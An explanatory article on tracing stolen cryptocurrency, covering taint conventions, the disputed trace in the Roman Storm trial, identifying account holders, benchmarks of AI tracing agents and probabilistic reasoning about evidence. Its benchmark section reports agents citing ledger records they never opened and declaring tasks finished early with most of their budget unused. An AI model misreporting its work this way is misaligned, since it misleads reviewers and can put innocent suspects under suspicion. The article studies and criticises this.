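An Ethereum address holds its ether as a single balance, like a bank account. If an address receives 10 stolen coins, then 30 clean ones, and pays out 10, the ledger shows all three transfers but not which coins left. Bitcoin keeps its pieces separate for longer, but the same problem arises when one transaction combines stolen and clean pieces and has several outputs.

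Tracers fill the gap with a convention:

- First in, first out assumes that coins leave in the order they arrived.
- Last in, first out assumes that the newest coins leave first.
- The proportional convention gives every payment the same share of stolen money as the whole balance.
- "Any contact taints all" treats every coin in the account as tainted as soon as one stolen coin arrives.

| Convention | Payment of 10 | The 30 coins left | Description of the recipient |
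|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 10 stolen | None stolen | Received everything the thief took |
| Last in, first out | None stolen | 10 stolen | Received only clean money |
| Proportional | 2.5 stolen | 7.5 stolen | Received a quarter of the stolen money |
| Any contact | 10 tainted | 30 tainted | Received tainted money, as will anyone the account pays later |

The last convention treats 40 coins as tainted when only 10 were stolen. It may suit a bank that wants to flag payments for review, but it greatly overstates the amount of stolen money.

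If the account pays its remaining 30 coins to three more people, 10 each, whom the investigator suspects also depends on the convention, even though the ledger entries are the same. First in, first out traces the stolen coins to the first of the four recipients, and last in, first out traces them to the fourth. The proportional convention assigns 2.5 stolen coins to each recipient, while the any-contact rule treats all four payments as entirely tainted.

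Sometimes the amounts prove a connection without any convention. In *The Tornado Cash case*, White gives the example of a service wallet that starts empty, receives $1,000 from one person and $500 from another, and then sends $600 to a mixer. At least $100 of that must have come from the first person, because the second deposited only $500.

If an account holds *S* stolen coins and *C* clean ones and pays out *P*, the payment contains at least *P* − *C* stolen coins, or zero if that is negative. It contains at most *S* or *P*, whichever is smaller. In the example with 10 stolen and 30 clean coins, the payment could contain anywhere from 0 to 10 stolen coins, so the ledger cannot show whether the recipient got any stolen money. A payment of 35 would have contained at least 5 stolen coins.

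A convention can be a reasonable way to calculate tax or share out losses, where people only need a consistent rule, but it cannot show what a particular person did. An investigator can ask her agent to repeat the trace under all four conventions. If the suspect appears under only one, she should say so in her report.

### Where the ledger stops

An exchange breaks the trail even if it keeps perfect records. When tokens arrive at deposit address D, Exchange X credits the customer's balance in its own database. Later, it moves the tokens to a main wallet that holds many customers' money. X makes this transfer, called a sweep, with its own keys and on its own schedule, without the customer having to do anything.

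The sweep therefore doesn't show what the depositor did next. He may have sold the tokens within a minute or left them alone for a year, and the ledger would look the same. When any customer withdraws money, X pays from the main wallet. Suppose a different customer then has X send tokens from that wallet to a darknet market. An agent that keeps following the money past D could wrongly trace the ransom to the market. The ledger trace has to end at D, and only X's internal records can show what the depositor did after that.

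A swap service that pools its customers' money also makes that money hard to trace, though it may have records that match each deposit with a payout. Mixers such as Tornado Cash are designed to prevent that matching. Tornado Cash's customers share a pool, so the ledger alone gives no basis for tying a withdrawal to one depositor over another. A customer can also have a third party, called a relayer, submit the withdrawal, so the new address doesn't first need ether from an old one to pay the fee.

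Careless customers still give themselves away, for example by withdrawing to an address they have used before. Such clues can support a strong inference, but the investigator should report it as an inference.

Using a mixer is also weak evidence that the money was stolen. Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case* describes the testimony of Shakeeb Ahmed, who stole $12 million in cryptocurrency from two exchanges in 2022. Ahmed had put his own money through Tornado Cash before the first theft, but never the stolen money. An investigator who knew only that a thief had used the mixer could easily have assumed that the stolen money went through it.

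### The victim's money in *United States v. Storm*

Ahmed testified at the trial of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors accused Storm of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Their first witness was Hanfeng Lin, who had lost about $250,000 to an online scam in 2021. Payback, a company that sells help recovering stolen cryptocurrency, had told her that $150,000 of it went to Tornado Cash.

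Taylor Monahan, head of security at the wallet company MetaMask, doubted this and traced the money herself. According to White, Monahan found Lin's transactions in separate court cases about the same group of scammers and saw no transfers from them to Tornado Cash. She thought Payback had mishandled a swap that batched many unrelated deposits and had mistaken other customers' transfers for the scammer's. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, repeated her analysis and agreed. The defence also found no connection and raised the possibility of a mistrial.

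Prosecutors then asked Stephan George, a special agent at the Internal Revenue Service, to trace Lin's money. George used the last-in-first-out convention and tools from Chainalysis and TRM Labs. According to L33tz's *How SDNY Saved Its Opening Witness*, about $150,000 went from Lin's account at the exchange Crypto.com to the scammer's wallet and then split among three addresses. Two of them received $60,000 each and the third received $29,000. At each later address, George counted a percentage of the outgoing money as Lin's.

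George concluded that 9.78 ether, then worth roughly $47,000, had reached Tornado Cash. DL News' *Roman Storm trial roiled by controversial testimony on stolen crypto link* describes a seven-step route, while Morris, in *No Mistrial For Storm*, counts roughly ten wallets, including some on branches that never reached Tornado Cash.

Under cross-examination, George said that another convention, such as first in, first out, could have led him to a different conclusion. He also said that his method could not prove who owned the accounts along the route. He answered "No, not at all" when a defence lawyer asked whether the trace proved that the hacker had deposited money in Tornado Cash.

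Inca Digital, a company that analyses financial risk, reached a conclusion between the two. Morris reports that the company found a potential link six to ten transfers away, but thought the money had probably changed owners on the way. The scammer could have bought something, for example, and George might then have followed the seller's money.

The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed less about the ledger entries than about what counts as following Lin's money. According to Blockworks, George defended last in, first out as a generally accepted accounting principle. But accountants use it to value goods, which doesn't require knowing which item left the warehouse. L33tz reports that some wallets on George's route held billions of dollars, which suggests that they belonged to large services. In a pool of that size, the convention assigns the newest deposit to whichever customer withdraws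 next.

A trace is also weaker evidence if many unrelated people's money would have led to the same place. Austin Campbell, who teaches at NYU's business school, raised this issue with L33tz and compared the trace to finding a car within two miles of a crime scene in Manhattan. An investigator could check this by applying the same method to a few hundred other Crypto.com withdrawals. If most of those traces also reached Tornado Cash within ten transfers, Lin's trace would be very weak evidence.

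According to L33tz, George had been asked to look for a connection to Tornado Cash, not to find out where all the money went. The spreadsheet he first gave the defence had 11 lines, and Morris reports that it left out wallets that had received some of Lin's money directly but did not lead to the mixer. An agent told to "find a path from this victim to Tornado Cash" could produce a similarly one-sided trace in minutes. Asking it to account for every coin would at least show how much went elsewhere.

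Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected a motion to exclude the testimony and left its reliability to the jury, The Defiant reports in *DoJ's Tornado Cash Case Wobbles After Jury Hears Questionable Evidence*. On 26 July, after George had testified, the government gave the defence a large amount of additional data behind the trace. Storm's lawyers asked the court to strike the testimony the next day, according to Lee's *In Tornado Cash Trial Striking of Agent George Testimony* (2025).

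On 6 August, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and could not agree on the other two charges (Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025)). The verdict does not settle where Lin's money went. The case never depended on her alone, since an FBI agent had traced the proceeds of several major hacks into Tornado Cash by more accepted methods. White, L33tz and Morris all criticize the prosecution, but George himself made the most damaging concessions. His trace supports the claim that money passed between wallets connected, through several intermediate steps, to both Lin and Tornado Cash, but it does not establish that the scammer used the mixer.

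### From the account to the person

Investigators can usually get a name when a trace ends at an exchange, because the law requires most exchanges to check their customers' identities. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (Deuber, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) treats the exchange's answer as an "argument from position to know", the argument that a source should be believed because it is well placed to have the information. In the paper's example, police follow a darknet market operator's money through a mixer to an exchange, request the customer's details, and then put that person under surveillance and search the premises.

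The exchange should know who registered the account, but it may not know who uses it. Criminals pay people to open accounts and hand over the passwords, or open accounts themselves with stolen identity documents. An account may also belong to a company with several employees, or to a small swap service that trades for its own customers at a larger exchange. In that last case, the registered name is correct, but the suspect is one of the swap service's customers.

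An account holder's name may be spelled more than one way. In a 2024 filing about frozen cryptocurrency, the Justice Department identified a Binance account by its user number, email address and registered name, and noted that a translation of the name spelled the surname differently. A database search for only one spelling might miss the account holder or return somebody else.

The Storm prosecution made a related mistake with a chat message. White reports that prosecutors, in the indictment, treated Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, as the author of a message about cashing out 600 million. A journalist had written the message, and Pertsev had only forwarded it. Prosecutors partly admitted the error but argued that he had adopted the message by forwarding it.

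The deposit itself is the weakest evidence of Daniel Marsh's involvement. Anyone who knows address D can send tokens there without Marsh's password or consent, and the tokens will appear in his balance. The investigator needs Exchange X's records of what happened afterwards. If somebody logged in from Marsh's usual phone ten minutes later, sold the tokens and sent the proceeds to a bank account he had used for years, it is hard to believe that he was not involved. If the login came from an unfamiliar device just after a password reset, and the money went to an address he had never used, he may be another victim.

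## How AI agents perform when they assemble the chain

A bad cluster, an outdated label or an arbitrary convention can mislead a human tracer as easily as a machine. An agent adds other risks because it also decides which records to fetch, which to leave out and when the work is finished. Researchers have measured these decisions mainly on the ledger trails of well-known thefts.

### From seed to report

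An investigator starts a tracing agent with one or more seeds, which are transfers or addresses she already knows belong to the case. In the ransom case, the seed would be the payment of 10 bitcoin to address A. She also specifies which queries the agent may make, such as listing the payments out of an address, and usually limits how many it can make. The language model reads the seed, picks a query, reads the result and picks the next query. If an address has paid 28 others, the model has 28 branches to choose from.

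A long trace returns more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model, called a harness, maintains a working memory. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes a harness whose memory has sections for findings, leads and notes. Findings are the movements of money that the agent has confirmed. Leads are open questions, and the agent must record the outcome of each one before closing it. When the agent judges that no lead is worth pursuing, or has no queries left, it turns the findings into a report.

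*LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) splits the work between an orchestrator that plans, a worker that runs the queries and a critic that tests the results. A checklist, called a belief state, shows which steps of the standard procedure are complete. The orchestrator ticks off a step only after accepting the worker's findings. This is meant to stop the model from skipping a check or guessing at a sum instead of using a calculator.

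They tested this design on the task that the swap creates in the ransom case, matching a payout on one blockchain with the deposit on another that funded it. The test data came from THORChain, a swap service whose records show which deposit funded each payout. The agent looked for deposits of suitable value shortly before each payout and ranked them by timing and amount. Across 1,200 swaps covering twelve pairs of currencies, the right deposit was almost always on the list, but it ranked first in only 4 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the pair. For bitcoin swapped into ether, the closest match to the ransom case, it ranked first 15 percent of the time and in the top ten 72 percent of the time.

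An agent that reported its best match as the answer would therefore have picked the wrong deposit in 85 of those 100 bitcoin swaps. These were fairly easy cases, because Yu and Knottenbelt kept only large swaps that finished within 30 minutes. They offer the output as a shortlist for an analyst. The model they used, GPT-4o, is old, but a newer one might not do much better with the same rules. A fixed script that applied those rules without a language model got almost identical results, so the weakness lies in the rules, since timing and value often fit several deposits equally well.

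The agent in *RiskTagger* (2025) takes its starting accounts from published incident reports, fetches transactions, and uses a language model to rate the risk of every account it reaches as high, medium, low or none. The model uses a list of warning signs issued by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. If the evidence conflicts, the agent runs the same model again to reassess the rating. A filter then selects which accounts to expand next, and a final module writes the report.

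The researchers ran the agent on the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It followed transfers outward through 20 layers and flagged 1,246 accounts as suspicious to some degree. Two of the researchers then graded a sample of 113 accounts and agreed with the agent on 95 (84.1 percent). In 17 of the 18 disagreements, the agent's grade was milder. In the other, it gave a "High Risk" grade to an address belonging to Bybit, the victim. The address had exchanged large sums with suspicious accounts, and the agent had no label identifying its owner.

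That mistake is likely to recur wherever labels are missing. In a sample output that *RiskTagger* prints for another account, the model describes the unlabelled addresses that account had transacted with as "Unverifiable but structurally risky". Most private individuals' wallets are also unlabelled.

The finished report also shortened addresses to make them easier to read. Thieves exploit shortened addresses through address poisoning, planting look-alikes in a transaction history so that someone follows or copies the wrong one. Yu and colleagues tell their own agent to compare addresses in full.

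### A record for every movement

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a test of tracing agents that does not depend on anyone's opinion of an account. They followed the Bybit money for 90 days across Ethereum and Bitcoin and divided the trail into tasks, 31 of which they used to compare the tracers. Each task has a hidden answer of 20 to 107 movements of money, 2,044 in total. The agent's query limit ranges from 98 to 510 depending on the task, about twice the number that a known route to the full answer requires. The agent must cite supporting ledger records for every movement it reports, and it may cite only records it has retrieved.

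A program called the verifier then opens the cited records and compares them with the claim. The verifier is deterministic, so the same claim and records always get the same verdict:

- **Valid** means that the records contain everything the rules demand for that kind of movement. For a crossing between blockchains, the agent must cite both the deposit and the payout.
- **Invalid** means that the claim contradicts the records, for example by giving the wrong amount, or breaks the rules for reporting a movement.
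- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing but nothing contradicts the claim.

If an agent reports the swap in the ransom case but cites only the deposit of 6 bitcoin, the verdict would be indeterminate. The money may well have come out at address E, but the agent has not shown that it did. A reviewer who could only mark claims right or wrong would have to guess.

Agents must stop tracing at mixers, at exchange deposits and wherever the records don't establish the next step. The hidden answers also exclude money that has mixed with other funds, which avoids having to choose between first in, first out and other methods of tracing mixed funds.

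| Tracer | Recall | Claims the verifier accepted | Precision | Query budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built harness, with GPT-5.5 | 75 percent | 98 percent | 92 percent | 47 percent |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 47 percent | 98 percent | 92 percent | 33 percent |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 percent | 95 percent | 87 percent | 16 percent |
| Breadth-first tracing, no language model | 88 percent | 98 percent | 78 percent | 92 percent |

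OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are general-purpose agents. GPT-5.5 found 75 percent of the movements when run in one of these harnesses and 47 percent in the other, so a buyer can learn little about how well a product traces movements from the name of the model it uses.

The simplest method, a breadth-first tracer, found the most. It examines every payment out of the seed, then every payment out of the addresses those payments reached, and continues until it finishes or uses up its budget. The purpose-built agent beat it on only 7 of the 31 tasks.

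However, the simple breadth-first program is more dangerous to bystanders than the purpose-built agent. In 113 places, the trail ended at an exchange or similar service that the task did not identify, so the tracer had to recognise it from its behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that the purpose-built agent stopped at 89 percent of the places where it had listed the outgoing payments and could have continued, while the breadth-first program stopped at none. The program followed the services' sweeps of customer money and reported 367 further movements, all genuine transfers with valid citations. In the ransom case, it would have traced past address D into the money of Exchange X's other customers.

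### Records the agent never opened

Claude Code's recall was 10 percent, although the verifier approved 95 percent of its claims, because the benchmark credits a movement only if the agent retrieved every record it cites. In 29 of its 31 runs, Claude Code cited records it had not retrieved. Those records exist and support most of what it reported, so its recall would be 54 percent if they counted. Applying the retrieval rule to the verifier's approvals would reduce the 95 percent to 23 percent. Codex cited unretrieved records three times in all, and the purpose-built agent never did.

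Most of the unopened records had appeared as single lines in a list of an address's activity, so the agent had seen that they existed and may have filled in the contents itself. Yu and colleagues suspect that some details came from training, since the theft was public before the companies released these models. Claude Code named the incident in 21 of 31 transcripts, although the task material mentioned neither Bybit nor the North Korean group that investigators blame. This shows that the model could identify the theft, but it doesn't prove that particular transfers came from its training.

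A citation in a forensic report normally implies that the record supports the claim and that the report's author read the record. If an agent cites a supporting record it never read, a reviewer can still open that record and rely on it for that link. She doesn't have the same basis for trusting the links she lacks time to check. The agent's success rate on a famous theft may reflect what it memorized in training, which won't include a freight company's ransom that never made the news. In a case like that, an agent that cites records without reading them could give a made-up amount or the wrong recipient, with a citation that looks just as reliable.

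Spot checks may miss the problem because most of Claude Code's citations would have passed. A reviewer has to compare the citations with the log of what the agent retrieved. Suspects in obscure cases are the most exposed, because no published account exists to correct the agent's errors.

### Long lists of other people's addresses

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent on many more incidents: 24 cryptocurrency cases between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. The agent, running on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, began each case with a few known transfers and had up to 50 rounds of queries to list the rest. Fu and colleagues ran each case once and compared the agent's list with annotations from two earlier studies of laundering.

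Mean precision was 80.82 percent and the median was 95.10 percent. In a typical case, the annotations did not support about one in twenty submitted transfers. A few very poor results pulled down the mean.

| Case | Transfers submitted | Annotated as part of the case | Precision by transfer | Precision by address | Recall by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATO | 333 | 51 | 15.32 percent | 0.70 percent | 100 percent |
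| Bitpoint | 648 | 49 | 7.56 percent | 1.16 percent | 94.23 percent |
| BadgerDAO | 6 | 1 | 16.67 percent | 28.57 percent | 0.53 percent |
| Vulcan Forged | 712 | 712 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 65.32 percent |
| Bybit | 2,085 | 1,964 | 94.20 percent | 99.20 percent | 0.98 percent |

Precision measured by address matters more to the people involved, because investigators ask exchanges about addresses. In the ATO case, the percentages imply a list of about 284 addresses, two of which appear in the annotated transfers. In the Bitpoint case, they imply about seven of 600.

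The agent seems to have gone wrong by submitting almost every transfer it saw instead of sorting them. It submitted all but one of the 334 transfers in the ATO file, and 648 of the roughly 658 it had retrieved in the Bitpoint case. Its instructions warned against adding "speculative transfers merely to increase yield", but also told it to find as many relevant transfers as the evidence would support.

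An address missing from the annotations could still belong to a launderer, because the earlier studies relied on public reports and known addresses and may have overlooked launderers whom the agent found. The 0.70 percent therefore can't be read as the share of guilty people on the list. An investigator would still have received 284 addresses presented as parts of one theft, with independent support for only two and no indication of which two. If she had asked exchanges for the names behind all of them, many people could have come under suspicion for a connection that nobody had established.

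Giving an agent a risk-scoring tool may make it more likely to trace funds past the last point that the evidence supports. *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this overrun in 51 tasks drawn from 16 Ethereum incidents, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Automated versions of first in, first out and similar conventions scored between 0.63 and 0.67, while an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.12. With an extra tool that rated how suspicious addresses looked, the agent completed 76 percent of the paths instead of 66.5 percent, but its overrun score rose to 0.22. He, Zheng and colleagues suspect that the ratings led it to follow steps that looked plausible individually but did not fit the case as a whole.

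In the Vulcan Forged case, the agent was more careful. It left out some outgoing payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it could not confirm the connection. This lowered its recall, but every transfer it submitted had support. In the Lendf.Me case, it omitted 193 annotated transfers that it had seen, 192 of which had a value of zero. A vendor that tuned its agent only for recall would train it to include transfers like these.

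### Branches left unread

An agent that includes too much in the chain may implicate bystanders. If it stops searching too soon, it may miss a payment that would clear the suspect.

All the agents that Yu and colleagues tested stopped early, with more than half their queries unused on average. The purpose-built agent left a quarter of the correct movements in branches it had not examined, and Codex left more than half. In one transcript, Codex declined to follow further payments because doing so would use too much of its budget, although two-thirds of it remained. Claude Code declared one task complete after 17 of 428 possible actions. The purpose-built agent missed the most correct movements where a single address had paid many others, a pattern that busy swap services also produce.

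In the ransom case, an agent might judge that the payout to address E fits and close the lead without reading the next page of results, which contains a closer match. A reviewer who checked every citation would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, she needs a list of the branches the agent did not open, with its reasons. Fu and colleagues recommend that agents keep such a record, partly because it would distinguish deliberate exclusions from oversights.

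An incomplete trace can look good when its precision is high, as in the largest AMLBench cases. Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit each had more than 48,000 annotated transfers, and the agent recovered less than 2 percent of them. Precision still stayed above 85 percent in all three cases. For Bybit, the agent's list was 94 percent correct but covered only 1 percent of the trail. The limit of 50 rounds accounts for some of the missing transfers, although the agent stopped work on Upbit after 34 rounds.

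Agents sometimes retrieve a record but leave it out of the report. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 annotated transfers but submitted six transfers, of which only the seed it had started with was among the 189. In the Bybit tasks, Codex reported only 44 percent of the crossings between blockchains whose records it had retrieved, because it failed to carry the memo on a deposit over to the matching Bitcoin payout.

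The wording of a request can narrow an agent's search by assuming that a connection exists. Fu and colleagues gave their agent the stolen transfers and, where available, a later sighting of the money, and told it to "determine which transfers connect them". The benchmark does contain a connection, but in a live case its existence may be in dispute, as it was when prosecutors in the Storm trial asked for a trace from Hanfeng Lin's money to Tornado Cash.

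### Different lists from the same evidence

A language model can make different choices each time it runs. When Yu and colleagues repeated their tests, average recall across the tasks changed by no more than one percentage point, but the purpose-built agent's recall on a single task had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. A suspect's case is a single task, so the average a vendor would advertise does not show how much recall could vary in that case.

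Fu and colleagues saw the same thing in the SpankChain case. Two runs with identical seeds and the same model submitted the same 30 annotated transfers. One run added 5 unannotated transfers, for a precision of 86 percent, and the other added 23, for a precision of 57 percent. The addresses were the same in both runs, so a reviewer who compared only addresses would have missed the difference.

Changing the model can have a larger effect. On the Bybit case, GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved 2.19 percent of the annotated transfers and GPT-6 Astra retrieved 1.95 percent. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's answer included fewer than 5 percent of the annotated transfers it had retrieved, while GPT-6 Astra's included 52 percent. A software update during an investigation could therefore change which addresses appear in the report even if the ledger has not changed.

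This variation is most dangerous to a suspect if an investigator runs the agent until it names him and keeps only that run. If she discloses every run, repetition is a cheap check. One run of the purpose-built agent cost about $9 in model fees, so she could run it five times and closely examine any link that appears only once. Agreement between the runs would be weaker evidence than it seems, because all five would use the same model and labels.

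### From addresses to people

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can identify a person. Yu and colleagues exclude real-world attribution from their tasks, along with speculative links between deposits and withdrawals at a mixer. Fu and colleagues score transfers and addresses. The results therefore apply to the ransom case at most up to the deposit at Exchange X. They give no error rate for the claim that Daniel Marsh owned the account or was the one using it.

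Both benchmarks also begin with a real theft and a correct starting address. Neither measures how often an agent reports a connection when none exists, or what it does when the investigator starts from the wrong address, and an innocent person needs to know both.

The scores also have narrower limits. ABF-Bench covers one theft, under rules that stop wherever the records are unclear. In its comparison, Claude Code and Codex differ in both model and harness, so it is unclear which caused Claude Code's citation problem. The main AMLBench results come from only one run per case, and a second run might produce quite different ATO and Bitpoint lists. Neither benchmark tested the commercial agents from TRM Labs or Chainalysis, whose private labels could prevent some of these mistakes and introduce others.

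### Evidence from seized phones

Investigators often use seized devices to connect an account with a person. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4 on a copy of the data from a Samsung phone used in a forensics competition, whose organisers had published solutions. The model read 2,000 database rows and extracted 42 items, such as email addresses, names and search terms, of which 40 were correct. The researchers' system then connected the items in a graph, and 68 of its 72 links were correct.

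Two of the four errors were among the five links between an email address and an app, and the other two were among the 24 links between a time and an app. In one case, the model linked an email address to Twitter because the two had appeared together, although no log supported the link. This error resembles a false merge in a cluster.

Khatiwala and colleagues also report recall of 100 percent, but they calculated it by assuming that the model had missed nothing. They sampled only every sixth row for the reliability check. A message that cleared the phone's owner could have been in a row they skipped, so the recall figure is not evidence that the model found everything relevant.

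The model was instructed to tidy up damaged text, which could alter evidence, a risk that ledger tracing mostly avoids. In one of the paper's examples, the raw record contains the name "heisenbergercarro" in an email address, but the cleaned version reads "heisenbergcarro" and has the highest possible confidence score. The difference may be a typing error in the paper, but in a real case, losing those two letters could send a demand for records to the wrong person's email provider.

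Unsupported claims were far more common when models wrote whole reports. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini, Llama and Qwen the same evidence from two phones and split their six reports into 612 claims. Of these, 163 had no support in the evidence and four contradicted it.

For one phone, all three models reported every one of the 27 facts that human reviewers had approved for inclusion, but none gave all the valid citations the rules required. Gemini gave 168 of 189, Qwen 145 of 189, and Llama none of 135. Claude Code had cited records it had not read, though they mostly supported its claims. Llama was given the evidence and reported the right facts, but a reviewer could not have used its citations to find them.

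The reviewers had judged that the other phone contained nothing to report. The models still made 65 claims about it, of which 38 had no support and one contradicted the evidence. Das and colleagues designed this as a stress test and don't present it as a typical investigation, but it is the closest any of these experiments came to the situation of an innocent suspect.

The phone experiments could not reveal early stopping, because the researchers chose the evidence and the models did no searching. They also show how much work a fair test requires when the evidence is not on a public ledger. Yu and colleagues' verifier can look up any Bitcoin or Ethereum record, but there is no public copy of a seized phone's data. For the phone with 27 approved facts, reviewers had to make 702 decisions about what its data fields and timestamps meant before anyone could grade a report.

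## How uncertainty accumulates across the steps

The trace to Daniel Marsh fails if any of its links is wrong. Suppose an investigator estimates the probability that each link is right. The figures below are invented, since nobody has measured error rates for these links, but they show how small doubts add up.

| Link | Probability that it is right | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| The ransom went to address A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
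| Whoever controls A also paid the swap service | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The same money came out at address E | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Deposit address D was Marsh's on that day | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Marsh himself used the account | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The last column is the running product of the probabilities. It ends at 0.74, so there is about a one in four chance that at least one link is wrong, even though the investigator was at least 90 percent sure of each. Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that learning whether one link is right would not change her confidence in the others.

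The 0.74 is not the probability that Marsh is guilty. All five links could hold, and he might still not have known where the tokens came from. The swap match could also be wrong, and Marsh could still have laundered the ransom by a route nobody traced.

The calculation helps her decide what to check. Removing all doubt about the ransom payment would raise the total only to 0.75, while raising the swap match from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.81.

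An agent may take far more than five steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the probability that every step is right falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The paper treats this only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from a mistake and one mistake can make the next more likely. Its example is a coding agent running on GPT-4, an old model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit.

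### When links fail together

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin to show why multiplying can mislead. Suppose two steps both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 0.25, but both succeed together half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, they never both succeed. For two steps with probabilities *p* and *q* and a correlation of *r*, the formula is:

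probability that both are right = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

In the ransom case, the swap match and Marsh's use of the account each have a probability of 0.90. The probability that both are true is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if their correlation is 0.5. Whatever the correlation, it must be between 0.80 and 0.90.

The whole chain likewise cannot be more probable than its weakest link, at 0.90. Its probability is lowest when the errors never overlap. Their probabilities then add up to 0.29, which leaves the chain at 0.71, so correlation can't make it much worse than 0.74.

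A greater danger is that the probabilities assigned to individual steps are too high. When Yu and Knottenbelt's agent matched bitcoin deposits with ether payouts by timing and value, its top choice was right only 15 percent of the time. If the swap match in the ransom case also relies only on timing and value, its probability might be closer to 0.15 than to 0.90. At 0.15, the combined probability would drop from 0.74 to 0.12.

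Correlation does more harm when an investigator relies on separate routes to the same conclusion. Suppose she finds another route from the ransom to Marsh, also with a probability of 0.74. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one holds is 0.93. If both depend on the claim that Marsh himself used the account but are otherwise independent, it is 0.87. If they always fail together, it stays at 0.74.

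It can be hard to tell how many independent routes a case has. US postal investigators identified an administrator of the darknet market Wall Street Market partly by tracing bitcoin payments. As Deuber and colleagues describe, one payment led to an email address that the suspect used with his real name, and others led to two of his accounts at a video gaming company. However, the money for all of these payments came from one wallet and had apparently passed through a mixer. The investigators said they had "de-mixed" it, but the criminal complaint does not explain how. If their method was wrong, all of these routes could have failed. A third gaming account was stronger support because the money for it came from a different wallet, which investigators also linked to the market's administrators.

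### The same percentage of different things

Suppose software screens 2,000,000 addresses, of which 1,000 belong to a criminal service. It lists 900 of those and wrongly lists 0.5 percent of the other 1,999,000, or 9,995 addresses. Only about 8 percent of the listed addresses belong to the service. If 0.5 percent is instead the share of listed addresses that are wrong, a list of 1,000 contains only 5 mistakes. This difference is important for interpreting *Ghost Clusters*, because its abstract does not state the denominator of its error rate.

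Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of screened addresses that belong to the service. The table shows the same software applied to larger and smaller pools, each containing the service's 1,000 addresses.

| Addresses screened | Correctly included | Wrongly included | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 900 | 95 | 90 percent |
| 2,000,000 | 900 | 9,995 | 8 percent |
| 20,000,000 | 900 | 99,995 | 0.9 percent |

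An investigator who has already narrowed the search to 20,000 addresses can rely on the result far more than one who asks an agent to search everything. Agents make the wider search easy, so investigators may more often rely too heavily on its results.

### Weighing a report with a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The software above includes 90 percent of the service's addresses and 0.5 percent of the others, so inclusion has a likelihood ratio of 180.

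To use the ratio, an investigator needs prior odds, the odds that the claim was true before she saw the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1,001 customers of Exchange X could have laundered the ransom and exactly one did. Before any trace, the odds that it was Marsh are 1 to 1,000. An agent's report then flags him. If such a report has a 50 percent chance of flagging the launderer and a 1 percent chance of flagging any particular innocent customer, its likelihood ratio is 50. Multiplying the prior odds by 50 gives posterior odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise the odds to 2.5 to 1, or about 71 percent.

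Both probabilities in the ratio are necessary. At Barry George's trial for the murder of the British journalist Jill Dando, the jurors were told that a particle of firearm residue was unlikely to be in his coat if he had not fired the gun, but not how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which gives a ratio of 1 and makes the particle worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal in 2007. According to the encyclopedia, the expert had not compared the same two claims consistently, so even the ratio of 1 was doubtful.

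### The prosecutor's fallacy

A prosecutor might tell the jury that the report flags only 1 percent of innocent customers, so there is a 99 percent chance that Marsh is guilty. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that the report would flag Marsh if he were innocent with the probability that he is innocent given that it did. Among 1,000 innocent customers, the report would flag about ten, and nothing in it distinguishes Marsh from them.

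*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes a version of the fallacy that uses likelihood ratios. Someone hears that the evidence is 50 times more probable if Marsh is guilty than if he is innocent, and concludes that the odds of his guilt are 50 to 1. That would be right only if guilt and innocence had been equally probable before the trace was considered.

Sally Clark's trial for the murder of her two baby sons combined this fallacy with a false assumption of independence. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or conditions at home could have put both children at risk. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent, because it is also extremely rare for a mother to kill two babies. By the Stanford Encyclopedia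 of Philosophy's rough figures, two natural deaths were slightly more probable than two murders. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake. Marsh's lawyer might argue that the report is worthless because it leaves a 95 percent chance that Marsh is innocent. The report raised the probability of guilt from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. That is far too low for a conviction, but it is a good reason to ask Exchange X for its login records.

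### Reports that agree because one copied the other

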